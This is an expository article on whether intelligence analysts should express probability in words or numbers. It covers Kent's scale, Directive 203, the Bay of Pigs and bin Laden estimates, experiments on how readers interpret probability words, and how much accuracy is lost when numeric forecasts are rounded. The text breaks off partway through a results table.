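# Words or numbers for probability in intelligence analysis: the critics of verbal estimates and their evidence

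## Probability words in intelligence reports and the argument for numbers

Governments ask their intelligence agencies questions that nobody can answer for certain, such as whether a neighbour will attack or where a fugitive is hiding. The agencies usually reply with words of estimative probability, which are terms such as "likely" or "remote" that indicate how probable something is. Some agencies also keep an official word scale, an ordered list of the permitted words, usually with a numeric range for each. Critics including the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the psychologists David Mandel and Mandeep Dhami argue that readers interpret the words differently and that information the analyst had is lost. They want analysts to give numeric probabilities instead of the words or alongside them.

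Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, describes how US officials interpreted the same verbal estimate differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Early in 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro in Cuba. They reported in February that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". David Gray, the officer who wrote the report, meant this as a warning, in the sense that a C on a test is a fair grade, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said he had read it that way. The commandant of the Marine Corps thought the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase "a fair chance" in their briefing papers, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

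Fifteen years later, Gray told a historian that the Chiefs had put the odds of success at about three in ten, and that he still regretted not insisting on figures. The number comes only from his memory of a failure that troubled him. McNamara said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan unlikely to work and had still considered it the best opportunity the United States would get. A percentage might therefore not have stopped the invasion, but it would have been much harder to mistake for an endorsement.

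### Kent's table and the official scale

Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Board of National Estimates for much of the Cold War, had met the same problem ten years earlier. In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint report by the US agencies, called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which shook the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he then asked his fellow board members, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

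Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to tie words to numbers. They first collected eleven phrases and attached odds to each, and found the distinctions finer than the evidence could support. On the second attempt they began with the odds and kept five steps:

- almost certain: 93 percent, give or take about 6
- probable: 75 percent, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50 percent, give or take about 10
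- probably not: 30 percent, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7 percent, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for matters on which the analyst could give no odds, and they allowed no modifier with it, which ruled out "serious possibility". The table has gaps, such as at 15 percent, which no phrase covers. Kent took "unlikely", listed as a synonym of "probably not", to mean about one chance in four.

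Some of Kent's colleagues pasted the table on their walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that loose phrases such as "may well" carry nuances that a rigid vocabulary loses. Their strongest argument was that there are probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers will not notice the precision of a carefully chosen term. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for badgering his associates.

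The official position has since moved closer to his. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now prescribes a seven-step scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), and analysts must use one of two sets of terms.

| First set | Second set | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
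| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The steps differ in width, from 4 percentage points at the ends to 25 for "likely" and "unlikely". An older seven-word scale from the National Intelligence Council, which produces the National Intelligence Estimates, spaced its words evenly. ODNI has amended the directive since 2015, among other things to strengthen the ombuds office and require annual training, but these amendments are technical and did not change the scale. ODNI's list of *Intelligence Community Directives* still included Directive 203 in July 2026.

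### Probability, confidence and "we assess"

Intelligence reports also signal doubt in ways other than probability words. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, in which they wrote "we assess" that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. The estimative verb "assess" marks the statement as a judgment but doesn't indicate how probable it is. The agencies also assessed that Putin's government had aspired to help Donald Trump's chances of winning. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgment, and the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. A reader could not tell from these confidence levels what odds any of the three would have given. The National Security Agency may have thought the claim less probable than the others did, or just as probable but based on weaker evidence.

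Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish probability from analytic confidence in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (2018). Probability is the analyst's estimate of the chance that a statement is true, while analytic confidence is the degree to which the analyst believes that estimate has a sound basis. Most people would say with high confidence that a tossed coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who has not followed an election may also give a candidate a 50 percent chance, but should attach low confidence to that estimate because it comes from ignorance.

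In practice, analysts conflate likelihood and confidence. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012) examined the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. The estimate's opening pages define the two terms separately, but its key judgments use "confidence" 19 times to convey probability and never attach both a probability and a confidence level to the same prediction. The estimate calls it "unlikely" that Iran would have enough enriched uranium for a weapon by 2013, which a president could take to mean a 10 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, held with either low or high confidence. The 2002 estimate on Iraq had a worse fault. Its statement "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs" gives no likelihood, which was the information policymakers lacked. Kent had wanted readers to take "we believe"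 and "we estimate" to mean "probable", but later reports did not give such phrases a fixed meaning.

Directive 203 now calls for analysts to explain both likelihood and confidence, and forbids them to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The rule prevents some confusion but does not define what a confidence level measures, and in the 2018 paper Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the usual definitions mix several things. They distinguish the reliability of the available evidence, the range of opinion a reasonable person could hold, and "responsiveness", meaning how far the estimate might shift as new information arrives.

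Reliability can matter even when the probability is close to certainty. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed President George W. Bush on a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that it belonged to a weapons programme, but his analysts could find no other part of one, so he reported the judgment with low confidence. Bush had said he would strike first only against an imminent threat, and he declined to bomb the site. The thin evidence mattered because a government that uses force has to justify itself to others, though the two authors acknowledge that it should have made no difference on a strict calculation of expected value.

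### Describing uncertainty instead of removing it

Friedman and Zeckhauser trace the confusion between probability and confidence to a mistaken goal. In their 2012 paper, they argue that many analysts treat a question about the future as having one right answer, and treat the remaining uncertainty as a defect that better information would cure. Analysts who think this way easily confuse probability with confidence, since the more evidence they have, the surer they are of the answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts instead to describe the uncertainty by listing the possible outcomes and giving the likelihood and consequences of each. Of the 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates they read from 1964 to 1994, 200 considered a single possibility without explaining alternatives, and only 16 used numbers of any kind, even counting phrases such as "close to even". Their example of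 good practice is a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, which laid out four scenarios for the next year with a rough probability for each.

They add that words work worst for small probabilities. An analyst who calls the theft of a Pakistani nuclear weapon "remote" may mean one in a hundred or one in a million. Those probabilities would justify very different policies, but the official terms don't distinguish between them.

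Officials and scholars often speak of an analyst's "batting average", the share of her predictions that come true, but scoring analysts this way encourages them to hide their doubt. Suppose an analyst in 2012 thought it 60 percent likely that Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, would survive the year. If she simply predicted his survival and got one point for being right, her expected score would be 0.6. If she instead reported a 60 percent chance that he would survive and a 40 percent chance that he wouldn't, and her score was the probability she gave to the actual outcome, her expected score would be only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

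Researchers on forecasting use two better measures. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated analyst gives a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent occur. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it does not. An analyst who believes the chance is 60 percent can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 if she says so and 0.40 if she claims the event is certain, so she does better by reporting what she believes. Both measures require numerical probabilities. They also require many forecasts, because a single event given a 30 percent chance may happen without the estimate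 being wrong.

### The bin Laden estimates

By the spring of 2011, the CIA had been watching a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where a tall man lived who never went out. President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that the man was Osama bin Laden. The leader of the CIA team said 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said about 60 percent, and most others reportedly said about 80. A "red team", a group told to argue the sceptical side, said 30 or 40. Obama complained that the numbers had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

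Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, say that Obama could have drawn a definite conclusion from the spread of estimates. They ask the reader to imagine two urns that look the same, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. You win a prize if you draw a red marble. Your chance is ½ × 40 + ½ × 80 = 60 percent, and to act on any other figure you would have to treat one urn as likelier than the other. If you think the higher estimate is twice as credible as the lower, you add a second 80 percent urn, and the chance becomes 67 percent. Applied to estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent with equal weight, the method gives 69 percent, well above Obama's figure. In an interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman said that by settling on fifty-fifty Obama had in effect given most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least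 credible.

A president who follows this advice asks for one number that weights each adviser's estimate by its credibility. Ideally the analysts do the weighting before they reach his office, because they know each other's habits and evidence better than he does. He applies caution when he weighs the consequences. He may refuse a 69 percent gamble because failure would be terrible, but he should not also lower the 69 to 50, which would count his caution twice. Finally, he asks how much the number could move if he waited, because this can vary even when the present estimate is 70 percent in each case. If the agencies have used up every source and expect to be somewhere between 60 and 80 percent in a month, he gains little by waiting. If they see a 35 percent chance of confirming bin Laden's presence within the month and a 15 percent chance of ruling it out, waiting may be worth the risk that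 bin Laden flees.

The average of 69 percent is calculated correctly, but its inputs are less certain than such a precise figure suggests. If the red team's estimate is taken as 30 percent instead of 40, the average falls to 66. If each person is counted instead of each figure, the average rises, because most of those present were near 80. Averaging also assumes that everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser themselves give an example in which this assumption fails. Two analysts both start from a 5 percent chance of war. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air exercises and moves to 40. If they had shared what they knew, both would presumably have gone above 40, so the average of 35 is too low. This problem was probably small in the Abbottabad case, since Morell recalled that everyone was looking at the same material.

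Bin Laden was in the compound, so the team leader's 95 percent earns a Brier score of 0.0025, against 0.25 for fifty-fifty. One outcome cannot show which of them judged better. The episode does show that an intelligent president received percentages and found them worse than useless, which is uncomfortable for the advocates of numbers. Friedman concedes that the confusion was in some ways more troubling than the one over "fair chance", because clearer language could not have resolved it. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said years later that such percentages were "not particularly meaningful" to him, although he signed the 2015 version of Directive 203, with its seven numeric ranges.

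### The argument of *War and Chance*

Friedman's book extends the argument for numbers from intelligence reports to foreign policy as a whole. He argues that anyone who sensibly backs an invasion or a raid must believe, even if they don't say so, that it is likely enough to succeed for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs. This is a judgment of probability, and it has to be subjective because no known method can determine such probabilities objectively in world politics. Friedman holds that any subjective judgment with content can be expressed as a percentage. He also claims, on empirical grounds, that analysts' percentages carry real information about events and that decision makers can use them sensibly. His evidence is nearly a million geopolitical forecasts and experiments with more than six hundred national security professionals. If all these premises hold, an analyst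 who has a number in mind but writes "likely" is withholding information the reader needs.

A hypothetical example shows when the lost precision matters. Suppose an action gains 3 units of whatever the government values if it succeeds and loses 7 if it fails. With probability of success *p*, the expected result is 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 7, which is positive only when *p* exceeds 70 percent. On the Directive 203 scale, "likely" covers 55 to 80 percent. At 55 percent the action loses 1.5 units on average, and at 80 percent it gains 1. A reader who assumes the midpoint, 67.5 percent, will decline to act, even if the analyst privately put the probability at 78 percent.

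The example depends on where the threshold falls. If failure meant losing only 1 unit, acting would be worthwhile at any probability above 25 percent, and "likely" would be enough guidance. Governments can also seldom state gains and losses in one unit, so the threshold may be as vague as the word. This limits how often a more precise estimate will change a decision, but it does not justify a vague estimate, because the analyst does not know where the president's threshold lies.

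### Whether a unique event can have a probability

An older objection is that some events can't be given a numerical probability at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the many houses that have burned, but analysts assessing the compound in Abbottabad had no such set of past cases. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that not knowing which of two events will happen does not entitle us to call them equally probable; experience must have shown that they occur equally often. He softened this in later editions. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war as an example of a matter with no scientific basis for calculating a probability, and wrote, "We simply do not know." Modern sceptics point to the complexity of world politics. James Mattis, a general and later secretary of defense, wrote in 2008 that it is "not scientifically possible to accurately predict the outcome"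 of a military action.

Decision theorists reply that the number is a subjective probability, which measures a person's degree of belief. Friedman and Zeckhauser show how one could extract it. Someone chooses between two bets with the same prize. She wins the first if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if a marble drawn from an urn is red, where 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If she bets on the leader's fall, she thinks it at least 30 percent likely. The share of red marbles at which she no longer cares which bet she takes is her probability. This works even if the event can never recur. Morell's 60 percent therefore described his beliefs, not a property of the compound.

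Friedman adds that sceptics cannot follow their own doctrine in practice. If no one can judge a policy's chances, no one can say that one policy is more likely to succeed than another, and most debate about foreign policy becomes meaningless. *Subjective Probability and International Politics*, the chapter of his book on this question, treats the doctrine as coherent but its implications as unacceptable to any foreign policy analyst. Keynes himself went on to say that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had weighed the probabilities.

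This refutes the claim that such judgments mean nothing, but it gives weaker support to the claim that each must be a single number. An official choosing between two policies with similar stakes needs to know only which is more likely to work, and the official in the invented example needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 70 percent. Replacing a range with its midpoint also assumes that all parts of the range deserve equal weight when nothing favours one of them, which is the kind of inference Mill attacked. Friedman and Zeckhauser defend it by showing the problem with rejecting it. People will often pay extra to draw from an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles instead of one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. If their choices reflect their beliefs, they think red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance of being drawn from the unknown urn, which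 is impossible. A sceptic can answer that these people have no exact belief about the unknown urn and dislike not having one, but the sceptic must then explain how they should choose, whereas the midpoint at least provides a rule.

None of this refutes a milder objection, that subjective probabilities may be meaningful but too rough for the difference between 60 and 70 percent to be more than noise. Whether that is true depends on analysts' skill, which can be tested only by scoring their forecasts.

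### What reviewers made of the book

Academic reviewers praised Friedman's book. In *Perspectives on Politics*, Rathbun (2020) called it the best book on improving decision making through empirical analysis since Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. Friedman quotes this line on his page for the book.

The more telling review of *War and Chance* came from a serving CIA analysis officer, writing under the pen name Heard in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence* (Heard 2019). He accepted that Obama should have read his advisers' estimates as about two in three, and that the agencies' many word scales include "nonsense charts" and encourage vagueness. He recommended at least parts of the book to every "poet" in the business, meaning analysts who prefer words to numbers. He noted that only the keenest supporters of numbers would go as far as Friedman, who wants exact figures such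 as 75 percent rather than ranges such as 70 to 85 percent. But he disagreed with the book's picture of government. Policy, he wrote, comes out of rivalry, existing commitments and domestic politics, and a careful estimate helps but does not determine it. Friedman faults advisers who compare options with one another and never ask whether any of them will succeed; Heard replied that officials rarely get to reopen a whole policy that way. He found in the book an "optimism, bordering on naivete" about how leaders decide, though he thought its challenge to analysts still stood. His objection concerns how much numbers would help policymakers and does not address whether they convey more than words.

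Purdue (2019), in a review of *War and Chance* for *Times Higher Education*, was less persuaded. He doubted that replacing "very likely" with 80 percent would make anything more certain, and thought that a better knowledge of the history of Indochina, Afghanistan and Iraq might have prevented more mistakes than any method of calculation. He also objected that nobody can put a probability on a threat that nobody has thought of, and that one such surprise can wreck the best plan. Friedman and Zeckhauser's 2012 paper contains a partial answer, the "catch-all hypothesis", which is a share of the probability that the analyst sets aside for whatever the report does not name. An analyst can assign 10 percent to "something else", but she cannot say how much harm it would do or how to prepare for it, so she cannot calculate its expected value. Probability words are no better than numbers when no one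 can list the possible answers, a situation that Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge in their 2014 paper arises often in intelligence and lies outside their argument.

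## How differently readers understand the official words

Psychologists use an experiment to test whether readers share a meaning for a word of estimative probability. A participant reads a statement containing the word and gives the probability she thinks the word means. Some researchers also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities the writer could have had in mind. The psychologists then compare her answers with other participants' answers and with the word's range on the official scale. If the same word appears twice, they can also check whether she interprets it the same way both times.

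Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, showed each of 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of 12 people, each joined to the centre by a line with a probability word on it. Participants judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group. Seven of the eight words came from the official British scale, and "roughly even chance" came from the US scale in Directive 203 (the ICD 203 scale). The highest and lowest answers for a word were 64 percentage points apart on average. "Remote chance" should mean at most 5 percent, but the answers ranged from 5 to 65 percent.

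A spread measured this way exaggerates ordinary disagreement, because the two most extreme participants determine it, and one of the 62 did not give higher figures to the stronger words. The medians are a better guide. For six of the eight words, the median answer was within 5 points of the midpoint of the intended range. The median for "likely" was 70 percent against an intended 65, and for "highly likely" it was exactly the intended 85. The other two words were far off, with "remote chance" at 30 percent against an intended 2.5 and "realistic possibility" at 60 against 45. Participants read "highly unlikely" as 10 percent, well below "remote chance", so a reader who saw both phrases in one report would tend to rank the two risks in the wrong order.

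These participants were reading English as a foreign language and had no key to the scale, which may account for some of the error. But "realistic possibility" is an odd phrase even to native speakers. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, asked 26 British analysts to describe various chances in their own words, and none used it.

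Each participant's own answers varied much less than answers across the group. Four of the words appeared twice on the chart, and participants gave the same figure both times in 84 percent of cases. But both copies were on the page at once, which made it easy to be consistent. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2022) made the test harder by asking for a best estimate and its upper and lower bounds separately, with other tasks in between. About a quarter of the intelligence analysts and more than half of the lay participants gave incoherent translations of "likely" and "unlikely".

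The Dutch experiment compared the words with lines of varying darkness and thickness, so it does not show whether numbers would do better. Dhami and colleagues chose lines because they reasoned that intelligence agencies dislike numbers but already use charts. Readers disagreed about the lines roughly as much as about the words, and their answers followed the intended probabilities more closely with words than with line thickness.

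### Keys, pop-ups and brackets

Agencies that use an official word scale expect readers to consult its key, so a fair test has to provide the key. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues recruited 924 members of the public, a little over half of them Australian, and showed them eight sentences from US intelligence reports, two each with "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". One group saw only the words. A second could click on a link to the ICD 203 key, and a third could hover over the word to see its range. The last group saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Everyone gave a minimum, a maximum and a best estimate of the probability the report's writers meant.

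The researchers scored each answer by its overlap with the official range. They divided the width of the overlap by the distance from the lower minimum to the higher maximum. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent, so a participant who took it to mean 1 to 15 percent had an overlap of 10 points out of 19 and scored 53 percent.

In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (2021), Mandel and Irwin objected that this measure is too strict. A participant who reads "likely" as 60 to 75 percent is within the official range of 55 to 80 percent, but she scores only 60 percent because her range is narrower. An analyst who writes "likely" means only that the probability lies somewhere in the official range, so a narrower reading is not a mistake. Mandel and Irwin re-analysed the data by measuring how much of the participant's range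 falls inside the official one, which gives this participant a score of 100 percent.

| Format | Overlap, original measure | Overlap, revised measure | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to key | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The last column comes from the original analysis. The revised measure raises every score and leaves the ranking almost unchanged. It also makes the words look less bad, since about half of a typical reader's range fell inside the official one even without help. But the link to a key, which is closest to what agencies provide now, added only 9 points, while brackets added about 30. Agreement was worst for "unlikely" on both measures.

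The key helps so little partly because most people don't open it. Only 47 percent of those with the link clicked on it at least once, and those who did looked it up for an average of two sentences out of eight. About as many used the pop-up, even though the instructions had pointed it out. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier study of climate reports in which participants opened the key only one time in eight.

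A key might still work for readers who consult it. Participants who clicked at least once reached an overlap of 44 percent on the original measure, but that average includes all the sentences for which they never looked at the key. Mandel and Irwin ran a better test in a separate experiment with 1,202 participants in Canada and the United States. Of these, 902 saw a NATO key on which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. The other 300, who all read a forecast in words alone, saw the same key without its numbers. Everyone could look at the key again just before answering. Among participants who had seen the full key but had only a word in the forecast, looking again improved agreement with the scale, but they still agreed with it less than people whose forecast included the range.

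A definition of "likely" that readers saw a minute earlier evidently does not fully replace their own meaning of the word, and training may not either. Wintle and colleagues mention research on weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for particular phrases but whose interpretations still vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

### Does the test favour numbers?

The NATO experiment also tested the numeric range without a word, a format that earlier studies of intelligence scales had lacked. Participants read a forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or would die. Among participants who had seen the full key, 40 percent of best estimates fell inside the official range when the forecast used only a word, compared with 69 percent when it used either the range alone or the word and range together.

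The test can fairly be criticised for asking for answers in numbers, since readers who have just seen "60% – 90%" can copy the figures, while those who saw only "likely" must translate it. Some answers from the people who saw only words suggest that they found this hard. Nearly a quarter of them answered exactly 50 percent, against 3 percent of those who saw only numbers, and the medians for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50. About one in ten gave roughly 50 as their best estimate, minimum and maximum, which suggests that they could not turn the word into a number. They may still have known that "likely" means more likely than not. The word "half" in the forecast could also have prompted some of these answers.

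Mandel and Irwin repeated the analysis without anyone who had answered within a point of 50. The medians for both words moved inside their official ranges, and the advantage of the numeric formats shrank but did not disappear. Not everyone who saw a numeric range can have copied from it, because about three in ten of them gave a best estimate outside it. Some of the error in these experiments is carelessness. Almost a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate below their own minimum or above their own maximum, and the format made no difference to how often they did so.

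Other experiments avoid the problem by never asking for a number. Dhami describes one in which 119 CIA analysts looked at spinners divided into red and black and said in words how likely the pointer was to stop on red. They used 170 different phrases. The average analyst used about eight, and only about 70 analysts used each of the most common terms, "likely" and "unlikely". In their 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel conclude that studies with numeric and non-numeric methods give compatible results. The disagreement over words is therefore real, but it is still doubtful how large the advantage of numbers would be if readers had to use the information for something other than writing down a number.

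Irwin and Mandel asked 41 intelligence analysts and several hundred lay people whether they preferred probabilities in words or numbers. Most of the lay people chose numbers and the analysts were about evenly split, though a majority of both groups considered numbers more informative. The review by Dhami and Mandel describes a similar, long-standing paradox, in which people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Analysts would therefore have to change their habits while gaining the least from the change. Both groups in Irwin and Mandel's study also confused probability with analytic confidence. A stronger confidence term should have narrowed the range they inferred, but it mainly moved the estimate itself.

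### Combining several estimates

Policymakers often have to combine several estimates. A plan might depend on two independent conditions, each of which the report calls "likely". ICD 203 defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, so the chance that both hold is between about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55) and 64 percent (0.80 × 0.80). The official word for the result could be "unlikely" or "likely". With four such conditions the chance is between 9 and 41 percent, and a reader who has only the words can easily miss that the plan will probably fail even though each condition is likely.

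*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, with between 26 and 343 participants each, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Some participants received the probabilities as words and others as exact numbers such as 0.75. Those given numbers answered more accurately and coherently, partly because they tended to work out the answer in their heads, whereas those given words more often guessed. The advantage held for intelligence analysts as well as lay people, and it did not depend on who used a calculator.

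The last experiment added a group that received numeric ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80", and these participants did no better than those with words. The bracketed ranges in the combined format that Wintle and colleagues tested make readers agree on what a word means, but this result suggests that they won't help readers combine several judgments. A reader with four ranges would have to multiply all the lower ends and then all the upper ends, and few people are likely to do that.

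### Choosing the words from evidence

Official scales mostly reflect what a committee thought sensible. An agency could instead keep the phrases, find out how people read them, and set the ranges to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015). Thirty-four Canadian analysts rated how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, could stand in for each of eight phrases. The average ratings gave each phrase a curve that peaked at the probabilities it fit best, and the researchers set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves crossed.

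They checked the resulting scale on 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of the analysts' readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53 percent for the ICD 203 ranges and 56 percent for those of Britain's Defence Intelligence. The figure was 58 percent for a cruder version of the scale, which used only the single number that fitted each phrase best. Most of the benefit therefore came from measuring the full spread of meaning, which required asking each analyst more questions.

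The samples were small, and the researchers' scale improved on the ICD 203 scale mainly at the two ends, where the official ranges are only 4 points wide. When the researchers dropped "remote chance" and "almost certain", the ICD 203 ranges did about as well as their own, because analysts don't read the extreme phrases as extreme. The Canadians' best figure for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, slightly above their 19 percent for "very unlikely", so the reversal among the Dutch participants was not just a problem of language. "Almost certainly" averaged 84 percent and "very likely" 83. A scale based this closely on how readers understand the phrases has no phrase that reliably conveys a risk of one in fifty, and Friedman and Zeckhauser find words weakest for small probabilities.

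Better ranges also can't do much about disagreement between individuals. Wintle and colleagues built a similar scale from the answers of 809 lay people and found that it matched the ICD 203 scale reasonably well, except at the extremes. If the official ranges are already near the average reading, moving their boundaries will not make two readers on opposite sides of that average agree. Ho and colleagues also applied their method to climate reports, fitting ranges to American readers and testing them on British and Australian ones. At most half of the best estimates fell inside these ranges, still well above the rate for the official climate scale. Ho and colleagues accept that no scale will suit every purpose, since people may read "unlikely" differently for the side effects of a painkiller and of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease.

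### The proposal to use numbers

Dhami and Mandel, who both co-wrote that 2015 study, had gone further by 2021. In *Words or numbers?* (2021), they argue that the faults of words are inherent, while training and practice can reduce the drawbacks of numbers. They acknowledge that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them, but conclude that intelligence agencies should reconsider their reliance on words. Numbers may also keep unintended advice out of a report, since Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability.

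The concern about numeracy applies to word scales too. In both large experiments, less numerate participants interpreted the words in ways that matched the official ranges less closely. The correlations were modest, at about 0.2, and people who are good with numbers have an advantage on a test that requires numerical answers. But the result does not support the idea that using words helps readers who struggle with numbers.

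The two remedies differ less than they seem to. Where the evidence is too poor for numbers alone, Ho and colleagues recommend a word together with a number, and they would let the analyst give a narrower range than the word's usual one, such as "very likely" with 90 to 95 percent. This addresses a weakness of the standard combined format, in which the range only defines the word. Mandel and Irwin warn that if a report calls an attack "likely (55–80%)", a reader may take the range for the analyst's own estimate, when the analyst may believe the chance is between 75 and 85 percent. They would prefer to drop the word, so that any range in the report can only be the analyst's own.

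Exact numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues point out that a reader may take "70 percent" to mean exactly 70, about 70, at least 70 or at most 70. A reader who takes it as a minimum will think the event more probable than the analyst does, and one who takes it as exact will think the analyst is claiming more precision than she is. A writer can remove most of this ambiguity by adding "about" or by giving a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound.

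None of the experiments on agreement described here tested that last format, or exact numbers on their own. They compared words with ranges, and ranges produced clearly better agreement. The evidence for exact numbers comes from the arithmetic experiments, where ranges did no better than words. An agency that wanted both benefits would have to print a best estimate with its bounds, and it would be inferring from two sets of results that the combination works.

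## How much accuracy is lost when numeric forecasts are rounded to words

Exact numbers help a reader only if analysts can tell similar probabilities apart. Mark Lowenthal, who had three decades of experience in US intelligence, doubted that they can. In his textbook *Intelligence* (2006), he asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and answered that the analyst is only "relying on gut feeling". If he is right, events rated at 70 percent should happen no more often than events rated at 60 percent, and rounding both to "likely" loses no accuracy.

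In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) scored a large set of numeric forecasts, rounded each one to the midpoint of its step on a coarser scale, and scored them again. If the finer distinctions were noise, rounding should not worsen the scores. It could even improve them, because moving a forecast towards the middle of the scale corrects some overconfidence.

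The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in a tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities online for questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The study uses 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project assigned some people at random to work in teams, and gave some an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Each year it named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that the superforecasters stayed accurate year after year, though they should have fallen back towards the average if luck had explained their success.

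### What rounding does to a score

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event the probability *p*. Her expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Rounding her forecast to *q* changes the expected score to *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)², so rounding adds (*p* − *q*)². Friedman and colleagues use "rounding error" to mean the percentage by which the score worsens.

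They treat estimative verbs such as "we assess" as a scale with two steps, because a reader can learn from them only that the analyst thinks a statement is more likely true than false. The midpoints of the two steps are 25 and 75 percent. Low, moderate and high confidence make three steps, with midpoints near 17, 50 and 83 percent. The table applies the formula to two forecasts. Each cell gives the rounded figure and the expected rounding error.

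| Scale | Forecast of 60% | Forecast of 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimative verbs (2 steps) | 75%, score 9% worse | 75%, score 166% worse |
| Confidence levels (3 steps) | 50%, score 4% worse | 83.3%, score 64% worse |
| Equal-step scale (7 steps) | 64.3%, score 1% worse | 92.9%, score 6% worse |
| ICD 203 scale (7 steps) | 67.5%, score 2% worse | 97%, no loss |

The same loss from rounding is proportionally larger for a confident forecast, because a forecast of 97 percent has an expected score of only 0.029, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 60 percent. Confident forecasts lose less accuracy on the ICD 203 scale than on the scale with seven equal steps, because the ICD 203 scale has narrower steps at its ends. A forecast of 60 percent loses slightly more, because the ICD 203 step for "likely" is wider.

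### What the forecasts lost

The results follow the same pattern. Each cell below gives the mean rounding error, with the median in brackets.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, in teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimative verbs | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
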